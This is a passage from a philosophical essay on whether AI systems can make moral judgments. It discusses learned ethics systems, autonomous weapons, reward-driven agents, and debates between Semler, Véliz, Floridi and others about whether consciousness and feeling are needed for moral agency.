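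Two systems that Semler describes show the strengths and limits of learning from people's moral judgments. MedEthEx, from 2006, learned to balance three duties of medical ethics from cases in which ethicists had clear intuitions about the correct answer. But a trainer had to specify how strongly each duty applied, so people did much of the judging before the program began. Delphi learned from data on people's moral views. It did better on moral tests than language models without special moral training, but its answers were still biased and inconsistent, and it handled changes of context poorly.

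The argument depends on what "codifiable" means. McDowell denies that anyone could state rules that would lead someone who followed them mechanically to the right verdict every time. A trained network contains a very long list of numbers and a procedure for using them, but those numbers need not amount to moral rules. If the first step is the claim that a machine needs rules of McDowell's kind, learned systems are, or might become, counterexamples. If it is only the claim that a machine's judgments must result from some computation, it is true, but McDowell's argument gives no reason to think such a computation is impossible.

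This reply removes an obstacle, but it does not show that any learned system makes moral judgments. Sparks points out that someone could build a machine that decides case by case, as particularists recommend, but whose judgments have no moral content.

MacIntosh (2017) defends robotic weapons by arguing that much of human morality consists of rules. He says people spend much of the most important part of their lives trying to discipline themselves to follow rules, which programmers could build into automated systems for law, policing and morality. On his view, robots do not lack a crucial feature of human morality. But people who discipline themselves to follow a rule can usually say why it deserves to be followed, and they sometimes decide that it doesn't. MacIntosh's comparison is better support for the claim that a machine could follow rules somebody had chosen than for the claim that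 it could judge whether they deserve to be followed.

#### The perfect imitator

Purves and colleagues think there would be an objection to using a weapon even if it matched good human judgment in everything it did. They distinguish mistakes in moral reasoning from mistakes about the facts, such as taking a farmer for a soldier, and mistakes in carrying out a decision. Machines might make fewer of the last two. *Should we stop killer robots?* compares a hypothetical soldier, who is conscientious but slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a weapon that does so 5 per cent of the time. The weapon looks like the better choice, even though it can't use moral reasons to guide its decisions.

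To show that reasons matter as well as results, Purves and colleagues describe a racist who joins the army during a just war. Most of the enemy belong to an ethnic group he hates. He kills only legitimate targets and obeys all the rules of war, but he kills out of hatred. They also describe a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules but does not treat the harm he does as a reason against doing it. Some such people do end up in armies, but Purves and colleagues think a government would be wrong to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, since it too would kill without regarding anything as a moral reason.

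Purves and colleagues support the comparison with two accounts of what it is to take something as a reason. T. M. Scanlon holds that a person takes a consideration as a reason when she has, roughly, a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of acting. Mark Schroeder holds that she does so when the consideration strikes her as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it when she thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues say that AI cannot have either attitude.

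*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill? (2022)* replies that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who might. But a weapon that cannot hate anyone could still reproduce the effects of hatred. If it learned to recognise threats from the records of soldiers who were quicker to shoot members of one ethnic group, it could repeat their pattern, as the lending classifier could repeat the habits of retired loan officers.

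Purves and colleagues do not think their objection settles whether to use such weapons, since they accept that the lives saved might outweigh it. They also accept that it would count against a hypothetical landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins raise the concern that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life.

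When applied to machines in general, the argument's weakest claim is that AI cannot have belief-like attitudes. Purves and colleagues have in mind narrow weapons systems that could not hold a conversation or play chess, and it is easy to agree that such systems take nothing as a reason. Extending the claim to every future machine requires a theory of belief that excludes them all, which a functionalist would reject. The examples of the racist and the sociopath do not support this extension, because both are people, and the examples show only that motives matter in beings that can have them.

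### Stepping back from a goal

Sparks has a different reason for doubting that current designs make moral judgments. His test requires an agent to ask whether an act would be right, which it can do only by stepping back from its own motives. Sparks calls this reflective distance and thinks an agent with a fixed reward function lacks it.

Many learning agents estimate how much reward they can expect. Sparks argues that an agent cannot use these estimates to examine its own motives and decide which to endorse. They only help it to get more of the reward it already pursues. At first sight, though, reward seems to have the features that make moral judgments puzzling. The agent does not decide what earns reward, yet that standard shapes what it does, and its estimates of reward are partly like beliefs and partly like desires.

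The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that would try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences were, and learn about them by watching what people do. He compares the danger of giving a machine a fixed objective instead to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food and his daughter.

Sparks thinks this helps only partly, because the machine is uncertain about what people want, which is not the same as being uncertain about what is right. Suppose a machine puts the probability that a town wants its stray dogs killed at 60 per cent. It scores killing them at +10 if the town wants it and −30 if not. The expected score is

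0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6

so the machine leaves the dogs alone, which looks considerate. Then the town votes heavily for killing them, and the machine raises its estimate to 98 per cent. The expected score is now

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.2

and it kills them. Its hesitation ended when it learned what the town wanted. At no stage could it ask whether the dogs' suffering was a reason to refuse.

Majorities have often wanted terrible things. Sparks mentions societies that preferred to keep people subservient because of their race or sex, and the way people now treat animals. Russell answers that cruel preferences would carry less weight because they frustrate the preferences of others. Sparks replies that cruel preferences should count for nothing, even if everyone shares them.

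A designer could try to stop the machine from ever becoming certain. Sparks is unsure whether this would be enough, since it isn't clear what would maintain the uncertainty, how the machine should act in the meantime, or whether a probability for each possible reward function could capture the kind of doubt that moral questions involve. He still thinks researchers may find ways to define agents, rewards and uncertainty that would give a machine reflective distance.

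Sparks's argument applies most clearly to machines that consult a fixed objective whenever they choose, as a chess program does when it scores positions. It applies less clearly to a network that was trained with reward but no longer receives any. Such a network might have acquired conflicting tendencies and might use some to check others. People may do something similar. A woman who asks whether her ambition is making her cruel relies on other things she cares about, and she did not choose all of those from a neutral position. Sparks himself asks what could end such reflection. If human reflection always relies on some motives that the person isn't questioning at the time, we shouldn't require a machine to reflect without them.

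### Changing the cost, the audience and the incentive

One way to test a person's motive is to change the circumstances and see whether their behaviour changes. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, give the example of someone who volunteers at a charity, perhaps only to impress a date. An experimenter could send the date to work elsewhere or make the shifts longer. If the volunteer leaves as soon as the date does, the work was probably a means to something else.

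Mao and colleagues add that a volunteer who carries on may just be insensitive to costs in general. They mention animal studies that distinguish purposeful actions from habits by making the result of the action worthless. Habits continue anyway. Applying the same idea to the charity gives a third test:

| Change | Volunteer who wants to impress | Volunteer who wants to help | Volunteer who comes from habit |
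|---|---|---|---|
| The date leaves | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Shifts get longer | Continues while the date is impressed | Continues up to a point | Continues |
| The charity throws away the food she prepares | Continues while the date is impressed | Stops or complains | Continues |

Researchers also measure how much an animal wants something by increasing the work needed to get it. A rat may have to press a lever twice for a piece of food, then 4 times, then 8, 16 and 32. The point at which it gives up indicates how motivated it is. Mao and colleagues adapted this method to test artificial agents, assuming that someone who acts for a moral reason will sacrifice more than someone who does the same thing for another reason.

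The researchers built a simulated world with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees. The researchers counted an act as help only if three things happened in order: the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. They made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a desert between the red fruit and the yellow, since the tall agent could not eat while crossing it. They trained the agents with deserts of various sizes up to 15, then tested them with sizes up to 20, including some the agents had never encountered.

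The tall agent's reward included the guilt penalty from the apple-gathering experiments but not the envy penalty. The guilt penalty subtracted an amount, β, for each fruit by which the agent was ahead. The researchers trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, the agent with the highest β kept helping the most, the middle one helped less, and the one with the lowest β stopped altogether.

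A simplified calculation shows why one should expect this order. Suppose the tall agent is well ahead and the penalty applies only once. Giving up c fruits so that the short agent gains one costs c, but it narrows the gap by c + 1 and so saves β × (c + 1). Helping pays when

c < β ÷ (1 − β)

The limit is three fruits for a β of 0.75, one for 0.5 and a third of a fruit for 0.25. The limits in the experiment were different, because the penalty applied repeatedly to running totals, but the agent with the larger β would still give up more. Its persistence therefore measures the strength of a motive that the researchers had built in. It doesn't show that the motive is moral, because an agent rewarded for a rival's losses would also give up a lot, and would do it to cause harm.

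Mao and colleagues accept that persistence can be misleading. They would call one agent more moral than another only if it tolerated greater losses when helping but responded normally to losses when nothing moral was at stake. They had not run that comparison, so they draw no conclusions yet about their agents' moral cognition. They suspect that if they removed the short agent, the tall ones would not understand the difference and would behave much as before, in which case the short agent's need could hardly be their reason for helping.

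People can also have good motives and still stop helping when it demands more of them. A volunteer who goes home when her shift doubles may have a baby to feed, in which case she is right to go. Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers, but would have stayed at home if his dog had needed him. She thinks his rescue still has full moral worth, because that worth depends on why he acted, not on what he would have done in other circumstances. A test of motive should therefore look at which considerations change the behaviour, as well as how much sacrifice it survives.

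An experimenter could tell a language model that its readers admire fairness, that they despise fairness, or that nobody will read its answer. If the model changed how it divided the money to suit the audience, it would probably be seeking approval or imitating someone who was. If its answer stayed the same, it might be responding to the other player's claim or just repeating a fixed answer, and the experimenter would also have to change the claim to find out which. Offering the model points for keeping the money would test incentives only if there were reason to think it wanted points.

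### Motives that came from somewhere else

Critics often reply that even a machine with the right motive would have it only because someone put it there. But natural selection gave people much of their concern for others, and parents and teachers shaped the rest. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people, and asks whether our view of its moral agency should change if we learned that it came from biological parents, a laboratory or a powerful magician. It is hard to say why the origin should matter if TJ's present motives are the same in each case.

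One possible answer is that other agents designed the machine's motives on purpose, whereas evolution has no purposes. The philosopher Derk Pereboom's argument about free will shows why this distinction is hard to rely on. He imagines a man, Plum, who murders someone for selfish reasons after weighing what to do. In the first version, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Most people think Plum is not responsible in the first version, and Pereboom can find no relevant difference between any version and the next. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth version either.

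Some of his opponents argue in reverse that if Plum is responsible as an ordinary person, he is also responsible in the earlier versions, as long as he really does reason and respond to reasons. Either way, design does not separate machines from people, since human beings don't deserve blame either if Pereboom is right, and a designed being could be responsible if his opponents are. A critic who wanted to use design against machines alone would have to find a difference between deliberate programming and upbringing that Pereboom missed. Moment-to-moment control is a better reason to deny a machine responsibility, because an agent whose operator chooses its every motive is hardly acting on its own reasons.

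Semler grants that children may learn morality partly as machines do, through scolding and praise. But as they grow up, children become able to reflect on the principles they were taught and to criticise them. Semler doubts that a machine can gain this ability by learning patterns and human preferences, and thinks that without it a machine cannot recognise moral reasons as moral.

Responding to blame is part of that development. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, useful ones should be able to interpret blame and respond to it appropriately. A small child may stop hitting her brother only to avoid another scolding, while an older one may see that it hurts him and stop even when nobody will find out. A robot that changed its behaviour merely to reduce the blame it received would be like the small child.

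Language models make this difference harder to assess, because they can already write criticisms of the principles they were trained on. But a criticism usually has little lasting effect on the model that wrote it. If a user persuades a model that one of its principles is unfair, the model may act differently for the rest of the conversation, but its network stays the same, so it will ordinarily apply the old principle to the next user. We would expect a person who sincerely came to see that she had been treating people unfairly to treat the next one better.

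## Whether moral judgment needs consciousness

A machine that retained what it learned about morality might still feel nothing about the people it had treated unfairly. Some philosophers think that an agent without feelings cannot respond to moral reasons, however well it behaves. Others think that feelings are only how humans respond to moral reasons, and that a machine could do so in another way.

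Both sides argue about philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that match humans in body and behaviour but have no phenomenal consciousness. A zombie cries at sad films and complains about the cold without feeling sad or cold.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Her moral zombie gives to charity, protects vulnerable people, and insults and betrays others just as human beings do, but it never feels empathy, guilt or remorse. It could certainly do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, because it lacks sentience, which she defines as, at a minimum, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. (A being that saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain would have phenomenal consciousness and still fail her test.)

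She calls algorithms functional moral zombies. They resemble people only in particular tasks, such as deciding whom to hire or jail. In those tasks they affect lives as people do, but she thinks they feel nothing. She admits she can't prove this, but adds that she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either.

Véliz first considers whether algorithms are autonomous. She goes through eight things philosophers have meant by "autonomy", using a list by Arpaly, and finds that most have no bearing on moral agency. Being able to act without outside help, for example, doesn't make a tornado a moral agent. Only two seem relevant to her. One is self-governance, the ability to reflect on one's values, endorse them and act on them. The other is reasons-responsiveness, which she thinks self-governance requires.

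Véliz argues that algorithms have neither. Some programs find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in the poorest districts who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such a program can't wonder whether it is preying on them, or leave for more ethical work. A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but Véliz says that her difficulty would only be part of the robot's instructions, not its reason for helping. The robot has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

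The advertising program is a poor example of what a lack of feeling does, because if an engineer gave it the capacity for pain and changed nothing else, it still couldn't question its goal. Véliz also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. That fairly described hiring and advertising software in 2021, but language models now often change their answers when a user argues with them.

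The zombie is a better test because it would question its work as often as a human being does. Véliz is more tentative about this case. She suggests that if nothing moves the zombie, its goals may not really be its own, since it can't feel that it approves of them. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain has responded to the woman's reason.

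Her argument has four steps:

1. A being that cannot feel cannot value anything.
2. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
4. Therefore a being that cannot feel is not a moral agent.

The first step is the most controversial. Véliz supports it by arguing that someone who is about to injure another person imagines the result, remembers what pain is like, flinches and stops. She calls this an "internal moral lab". She thinks a moral agent must have felt some pain, though not every kind, since a woman who has never given birth can still sympathise with one in labour. She also appeals to David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without passions. For a machine without feelings, she says, "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. This describes the evolved chess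 pieces and their 13 weights well, but her critics deny that it must be true of every being without feelings.

Véliz also predicts that nothing without sentience will ever identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. The philosopher James Moor distinguished explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out solutions, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Because of this prediction, Véliz thinks the two categories are the same. The zombie can't support the prediction, since by definition it responds as people do. If a machine one day proved the prediction wrong, Véliz could still maintain that the machine was not a moral agent.

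### Deliberation, blame and the concept of wrongness

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma starts from a widely accepted account on which moral agents can choose freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases. A moral agent has to see, for instance, that firing a loaded gun at a person's head raises the question of wrongful harm. Himma also thinks that people, unlike dogs, are rational agents because they can deliberate on reasons. He argues that each of these conditions presupposes consciousness, though none mentions it. He says that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

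Deliberation may not need conscious experience. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that the capacities behind practical rationality, such as holding beliefs and weighing goals, are dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, whether or not it feels anything. Similarly, a machine could count as deliberating if its decision would change appropriately with the considerations put to it. They concede that it is harder to dismiss the claim that moral competence needs consciousness.

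Himma's point about praise and punishment concerns responsibility more than judgment. A defendant might know that he had done wrong even if punishing him would be pointless. There are also practical reasons for caution about blame, but they conflict. Véliz fears that if people blame algorithms, the designers and companies responsible for the harm will escape. Behdadi and Munthe would rather mistakenly treat some things as moral agents than exclude real ones. Neither concern is evidence about whether a machine is a moral agent.

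Raffaele Rodogno, another philosopher, more directly challenges the idea that a machine without feelings could judge something to be wrong. Semler (2025) sets out Rodogno's argument and rejects it in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Rodogno holds that using the concept of moral wrongness correctly requires a mastery of when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it with the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that measures the frequency of the light from whatever she touches could identify red things and draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw. But colours are also connected with moods such as calm or tiredness, and Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp those connections, because they depend on what the colours look like. He thinks that someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

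Semler gives three replies. First, Rodogno asks too much, since the blind woman does not lack the concept of red just because she cannot make some inferences about it. Semler cites a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether Mary learns something when she first sees red, but according to Semler they assume she already has the concept. Second, the blind woman could learn that blue calms people and find out why. She could even guess that red suggests anger because people associate it with fire and blood. Third, nobody has shown that a being without moral emotions would misuse the word "wrong", and a zombie would use it exactly as people do.

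The first two replies show that a person can know a great deal about red without seeing it. But the blind woman depends on sighted people, who told her which things are red and how red affects them. If wrongness resembles redness, a machine without feelings might depend on people in the same way, and be unable to judge a new kind of act until they had reacted to it. The analogy may also be a bad one, because redness plausibly depends on how things look to people, while many philosophers deny that the wrongness of cruelty depends on how anyone feels about it. Emotionists, who tie moral concepts to emotions, will find Rodogno's comparison more convincing than their opponents do.

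### Semler's robot

Semler imagines philosophers helping computer scientists build a robot that is a moral agent. The robot can have any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. It can therefore have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. Semler thinks moral agents need access consciousness, but she argues that the robot could have the other four main capacities they need without feeling anything.

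The robot must first be able to act, which on the standard theory means that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does in the right way. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. This belief leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea may likewise want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, without any feeling of wanting. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself. Many modern followers of Hume define desire by what it does, so Véliz cannot show from their theory alone that feeling is required.

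Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, though, so an opponent could say that their unfelt states count as beliefs and desires only because they belong to minds that also have experiences. Semler's examples do not rule this out, but her opponent would have to explain why, since experience plays no part in most theories of belief.

Second, the robot needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. By Semler's fairly high standard for having a concept, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A being with moral concepts should also be able to tell moral rules from mere conventions. Pain is the hardest case for her, because it seems one has to feel pain to know what it is. She answers that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use to think about the pain of others. A robot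 with this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

Third, the robot must respond to moral reasons, which Semler divides into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons and adjusting its decisions to them. In one example, Aleks can go home by a quick route that would injure a bystander or by a slower one that would harm nobody. He has to notice that the quick route would injure someone and count that against taking it. Someone who reads faces badly might know that another person's pain is a reason not to do something but often fail to notice the pain. Aleks must also be able to change his choice when the reasons change, just as someone dividing money between two people should reconsider if they learn that one has stolen from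 the other. The robot could learn of a person's pain from activity in the person's nervous system or by being told.

Véliz holds that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull. Semler accepts that people often feel this pull and that it usually makes them quicker and more accurate. But she says that if we learned someone had made a series of flexible moral decisions without any influence from feelings, we would not conclude that the person had failed to respond to reasons. Feelings also mislead people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect the weapons' decisions.

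Semler's robot might believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right and therefore help. She thinks it would have acted for a moral reason and could deserve praise, although praising it to make it happy would be a mistake. This argument partly answers Himma, because a being can deserve praise without being able to enjoy it. Semler acknowledges that the argument will not convince people who think emotions are central to responsibility itself.

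The fourth capacity is moral understanding. Someone could follow a moral rulebook, give each reason the right weight and act accordingly, but not understand why the reasons matter. Semler takes her account of understanding from Alison Hills, who lists six abilities. Suppose that a nurse told a man's employer about his illness, and that this was wrong because the man had spoken to her in confidence. A person who understands why it was wrong can:

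1. follow someone else's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that it was wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that he had spoken in confidence;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a lawyer who tells a journalist about a client's divorce;
5. give the breach of confidence as the explanation when told that the nurse acted wrongly;
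6. give the corresponding explanation for the lawyer.

Semler argues that these are abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new situations, and that none of them requires feeling. Researchers can also test for them. Language models already write answers that seem to display all six, at least in familiar cases, but these answers may only imitate explanations in the training text.

#### Understanding pain without having felt any

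Véliz would say that the robot still doesn't understand what it does to people when it hurts them. Semler replies that moral understanding always extends beyond a person's own experience. If someone claimed to understand severe depression because she had been sad, a person with severe depression could fairly object. A person who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

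These examples show that one can understand a particular harm without having suffered it. Véliz already accepts this, as her childbirth example shows, but she claims that one needs some experience of pleasure and pain. Everyone in Semler's examples has had that experience. A person who has never been a refugee has probably been cold, frightened and homesick. Semler sees this gap and calls her own claim "to some extent, speculative", because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt a little pain could help someone understand the rest of morality, including wrongs that hurt nobody. The second request is hard to meet. Breaking a promise to someone who has since died causes that person no pain, and it is not obvious how remembering a toothache would help anyone see why it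 is wrong.

#### Wanting to do right without feeling it

A last objection is that the robot would have no motive to be moral. People feel good when they help and guilty when they don't. Semler answers that if such feelings were the only possible motive, everyone who helped would be doing so for pleasure or relief. That is a form of psychological egoism, which most philosophers reject. She adds that a robot without feelings could still want others to be well off. It might even have more desires for the good of others than for its own, since it would enjoy nothing it got for itself.

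The point about egoism works against anyone who thinks that people help in order to feel better, but Véliz doesn't have to think that. A mother who is distressed by her son's illness wants him to recover, and a pill that removed only her distress would not satisfy her. Véliz can say that her distress is part of caring about him. Semler's better reply is that a desire for his recovery could motivate her to help him even if she felt no distress. Much of the disagreement between the two philosophers is about whether such a desire would amount to caring.

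Semler does not claim that existing systems are moral agents. She says that using moral words accurately is not enough to have moral concepts, and that simple chatbots do not qualify. She also expects the four capacities to be difficult to build, especially in a machine that cannot rely on feeling as people do. She concludes that a lack of consciousness is not a reason to rule out such a machine in advance, though she says this may only shift the burden of proof to those who think it is.

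### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopaths are real people, so they might provide better evidence than zombies. They often harm others without remorse or sympathy, although many are intelligent and some have unusually high IQs. Véliz says they can report what other people consider right and wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. She cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that they are not full moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. She takes psychopaths to show what happens to moral agency when moral emotions are missing.

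But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they are sentient. Véliz answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions, which depend on sentience, may be necessary too. She also cites research suggesting that more callous people tend to tolerate more pain, and proposes that psychopaths may be less sentient than others. This correlation can't show that insensitivity to pain causes callousness, and even if it did, feeling less pain is very different from feeling nothing.

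Semler describes two other ways to interpret psychopathy. Psychopaths might understand morality but not act on it, which would make them bad moral agents. Or they might fall short of moral agency because they also have trouble governing themselves rationally. If someone can't stick to a plan that serves their own interests, their failure to respond to the interests of others may not come from a lack of sympathy.

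Autism has led philosophers to opposite conclusions. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and make moral judgments, so empathy is not necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that there are two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to represent what another person is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy is the tendency to share the feeling. On this account, the two groups have opposite profiles:

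| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | High | Low |
| Autistic people | Low | High |

Aaltola concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy, which involves consciousness. But the row for autistic people rests on the "empathy imbalance hypothesis", and Kennett assumes something different about them. Autistic people also differ widely from one another, so either description will be wrong about many of them. Semler objects that Aaltola's comparison doesn't rule out other explanations of psychopathy. If psychopaths fail as moral agents because of poor self-control, their low affective empathy may have little to do with it.

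Evidence from these two groups cannot settle whether consciousness is necessary, because everyone in both groups is conscious. It could show at most that human moral agency depends on certain emotions. Someone can accept Véliz's view of psychopaths and still reject her conclusion about consciousness, as Neil Levy's position shows. According to Madva's *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019), Levy holds that phenomenal consciousness is entirely unnecessary for moral responsibility and that only access consciousness matters. Madva argues against him, drawing partly on neuroscience.

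### Whether feeling is part of responding to reasons

When a woman sees a child fall off a bicycle, she winces and runs to help. Semler would say the wince helps her notice the child's pain and act quickly, and that a robot might achieve the same result in another way. Véliz would say that without the wince, or something like it, the child's pain could not be her reason for helping. They can agree on everything that happens in the woman's mind and still disagree about whether the feeling is a means of responding to that reason or part of the response itself.

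Other abilities provide models for both views. Bats navigate a room by listening to echoes and people by looking, but both really navigate. A laboratory instrument that analyses wine does not taste it, however accurate the analysis. A machine without feeling could respond to moral reasons if doing so is like navigating, but if it is like tasting, the machine could only produce the same reports as a being that does respond to them.

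Experiments on people cannot show which model is right. Researchers might find that drugs that dull emotion also change moral judgments, but that would show only how humans respond to reasons. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) likewise holds that observation alone cannot settle whether experience is part of being a complete moral agent or only a useful correlate of it. The question is then one for metaphysics and ethics.

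Ordinary cases count somewhat against the tasting model. An exhausted doctor may get up at night to see a patient because she thinks she ought to, while feeling nothing but tiredness. It would be harsh to deny that she is responding to a moral reason. Véliz could reply that the doctor has cared about patients in the past and that her sense of duty depends on those feelings. That reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that each response to a moral reason must involve a feeling at the time. It leaves only the claim that a moral agent must have felt something at some point, which no human case can test because every human moral agent has felt something.

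Recent work has not produced agreement. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen points out that autonomy entails phenomenal consciousness on some plausible views, and thinks philosophers have neglected the connection. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists Semler among writers who do not require consciousness. Many of them, though, are discussing whether an AI system could have welfare, rights or moral standing, which is a different question, because a machine might be able to act wrongly even if it could not itself be wronged.

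Semler herself thinks consciousness may matter for other reasons. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she argues that we sometimes shouldn't be indifferent to whether a human or a nonconscious machine makes a moral decision, even if both are genuine moral agents. Unlike a person, the machine would not feel emotions and could not be wronged, and she thinks this matters in some relationships and for some kinds of responsibility. For example, a convicted man might reasonably want the judge who sentences him to know what it would be like to lose ten years to prison.

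## Whether functional equivalence would be enough

Semler and Véliz disagree about what a machine would lack if it felt nothing. Other philosophers ask what a machine would need to count as a moral agent. Some require only the right behaviour, while functionalists also require the right inner organisation. An argument against one of these views often doesn't apply to the other.

### Morality without a mind

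Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they call "mind-less morality". They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to its surroundings and acts on them), autonomous (it can also change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or evil.

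Whether a system has the three properties depends on what the observer looks at. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, illustrates this with a matchbox machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, which plays noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of the 304 positions it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator throws away the beads picked during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

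Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, so the machine plays red half the time. It plays red and loses, which leaves one red bead and two blue. Next time it plays blue and wins, which leaves one red and five blue, so it will now play blue five times in six. After enough games it stops losing.

Someone who watches the machine play a single game sees no learning and has no reason to call it adaptable. Someone who watches a long tournament sees it improve and should call it an agent. Someone who also reads the operator's instructions sees a fixed rule for moving beads, and Floridi says that at that level the machine isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent. He thinks the tournament view suits modern software because users usually can't read the code.

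This makes agency depend too much on what observers don't know. If neuroscientists discovered fixed rules by which a woman's brain changes as she learns, she would still be an agent. Floridi warns that if tracing a machine's behaviour to its designer were enough to deny it moral agency, neuroscience might one day force us to deny that people have it. That is a good reason not to deny agency just because behaviour can be explained, but it also counts against his verdict that the matchboxes stop being an agent once someone has read the instructions.

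#### The chess program and the classifier

Deep Blue was interactive, and it changed its own state as it calculated, but its rules stayed the same during a game. AlphaZero was adaptable during training in the way the matchboxes are. Neither did much good or evil, because little of moral importance usually depends on a chess game. But suppose a man has bet his family's savings on a game against a program that is still learning. Its moves can now ruin the family, so the program would seem to qualify as a moral agent because of a bet it has no information about.

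The bank's classifier has serious moral effects but fails the test in other ways. It responds only when an application arrives, and its thresholds stay fixed until an engineer changes them. It would pass if it retrained itself every night on the latest repayments, at least for an observer who couldn't see the code. The redlining bank's classifier would also pass with the same nightly retraining. So classifiers pass or fail the test for reasons unrelated to fairness.

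Floridi and Sanders would not be troubled by this, because their test only identifies sources of good and evil. To rate an agent, they use a threshold. People choose a quantity and decide how far it may stray, and the agent is morally good as long as it stays within the limit. Floridi describes a future hospital thermostat that monitors patients and counts as good if it keeps their well-being close enough to the desired level. For a lending classifier, the rule might be

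gap in false-positive rates ≤ 2 percentage points

The classifier that wrongly refused 20 per cent of good borrowers in one group and 5 per cent in the other would count as evil because of the 15-point gap. But its refusals had the same predictive value in both groups, so it would count as good if people had chosen that metric instead. Floridi acknowledges that people set the tolerance using ethical judgment, so the judgment about what fairness requires is theirs.

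#### Causing harm and deserving blame

Floridi concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, but he distinguishes being the source of a good or evil act, which he calls accountability, from being responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that saves lives is the source of that good, although the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus was the source of evil when he killed his father and married his mother, but he was not to blame because he had tried hard to avoid both.

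The distinction is useful, but "moral agent" ordinarily means a being that can be responsible, so Floridi and Sanders have applied the term to something weaker. A critic can accept everything they say about sources of harm and still deny that the classifier is a moral agent in the usual sense. Calling both the dog and Oedipus "sources" also obscures the fact that Oedipus, unlike the dog, could understand what he had done and was horrified by it.

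Brey (2014) proposes studying how artefacts act as moral factors in the arrangements they belong to, without calling them agents. He thinks some future robots may be able to deliberate morally but will probably still lack important features of human agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) reverses the method of Floridi and Sanders to highlight differences between human moral agents and computers.

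### Criteria for language models

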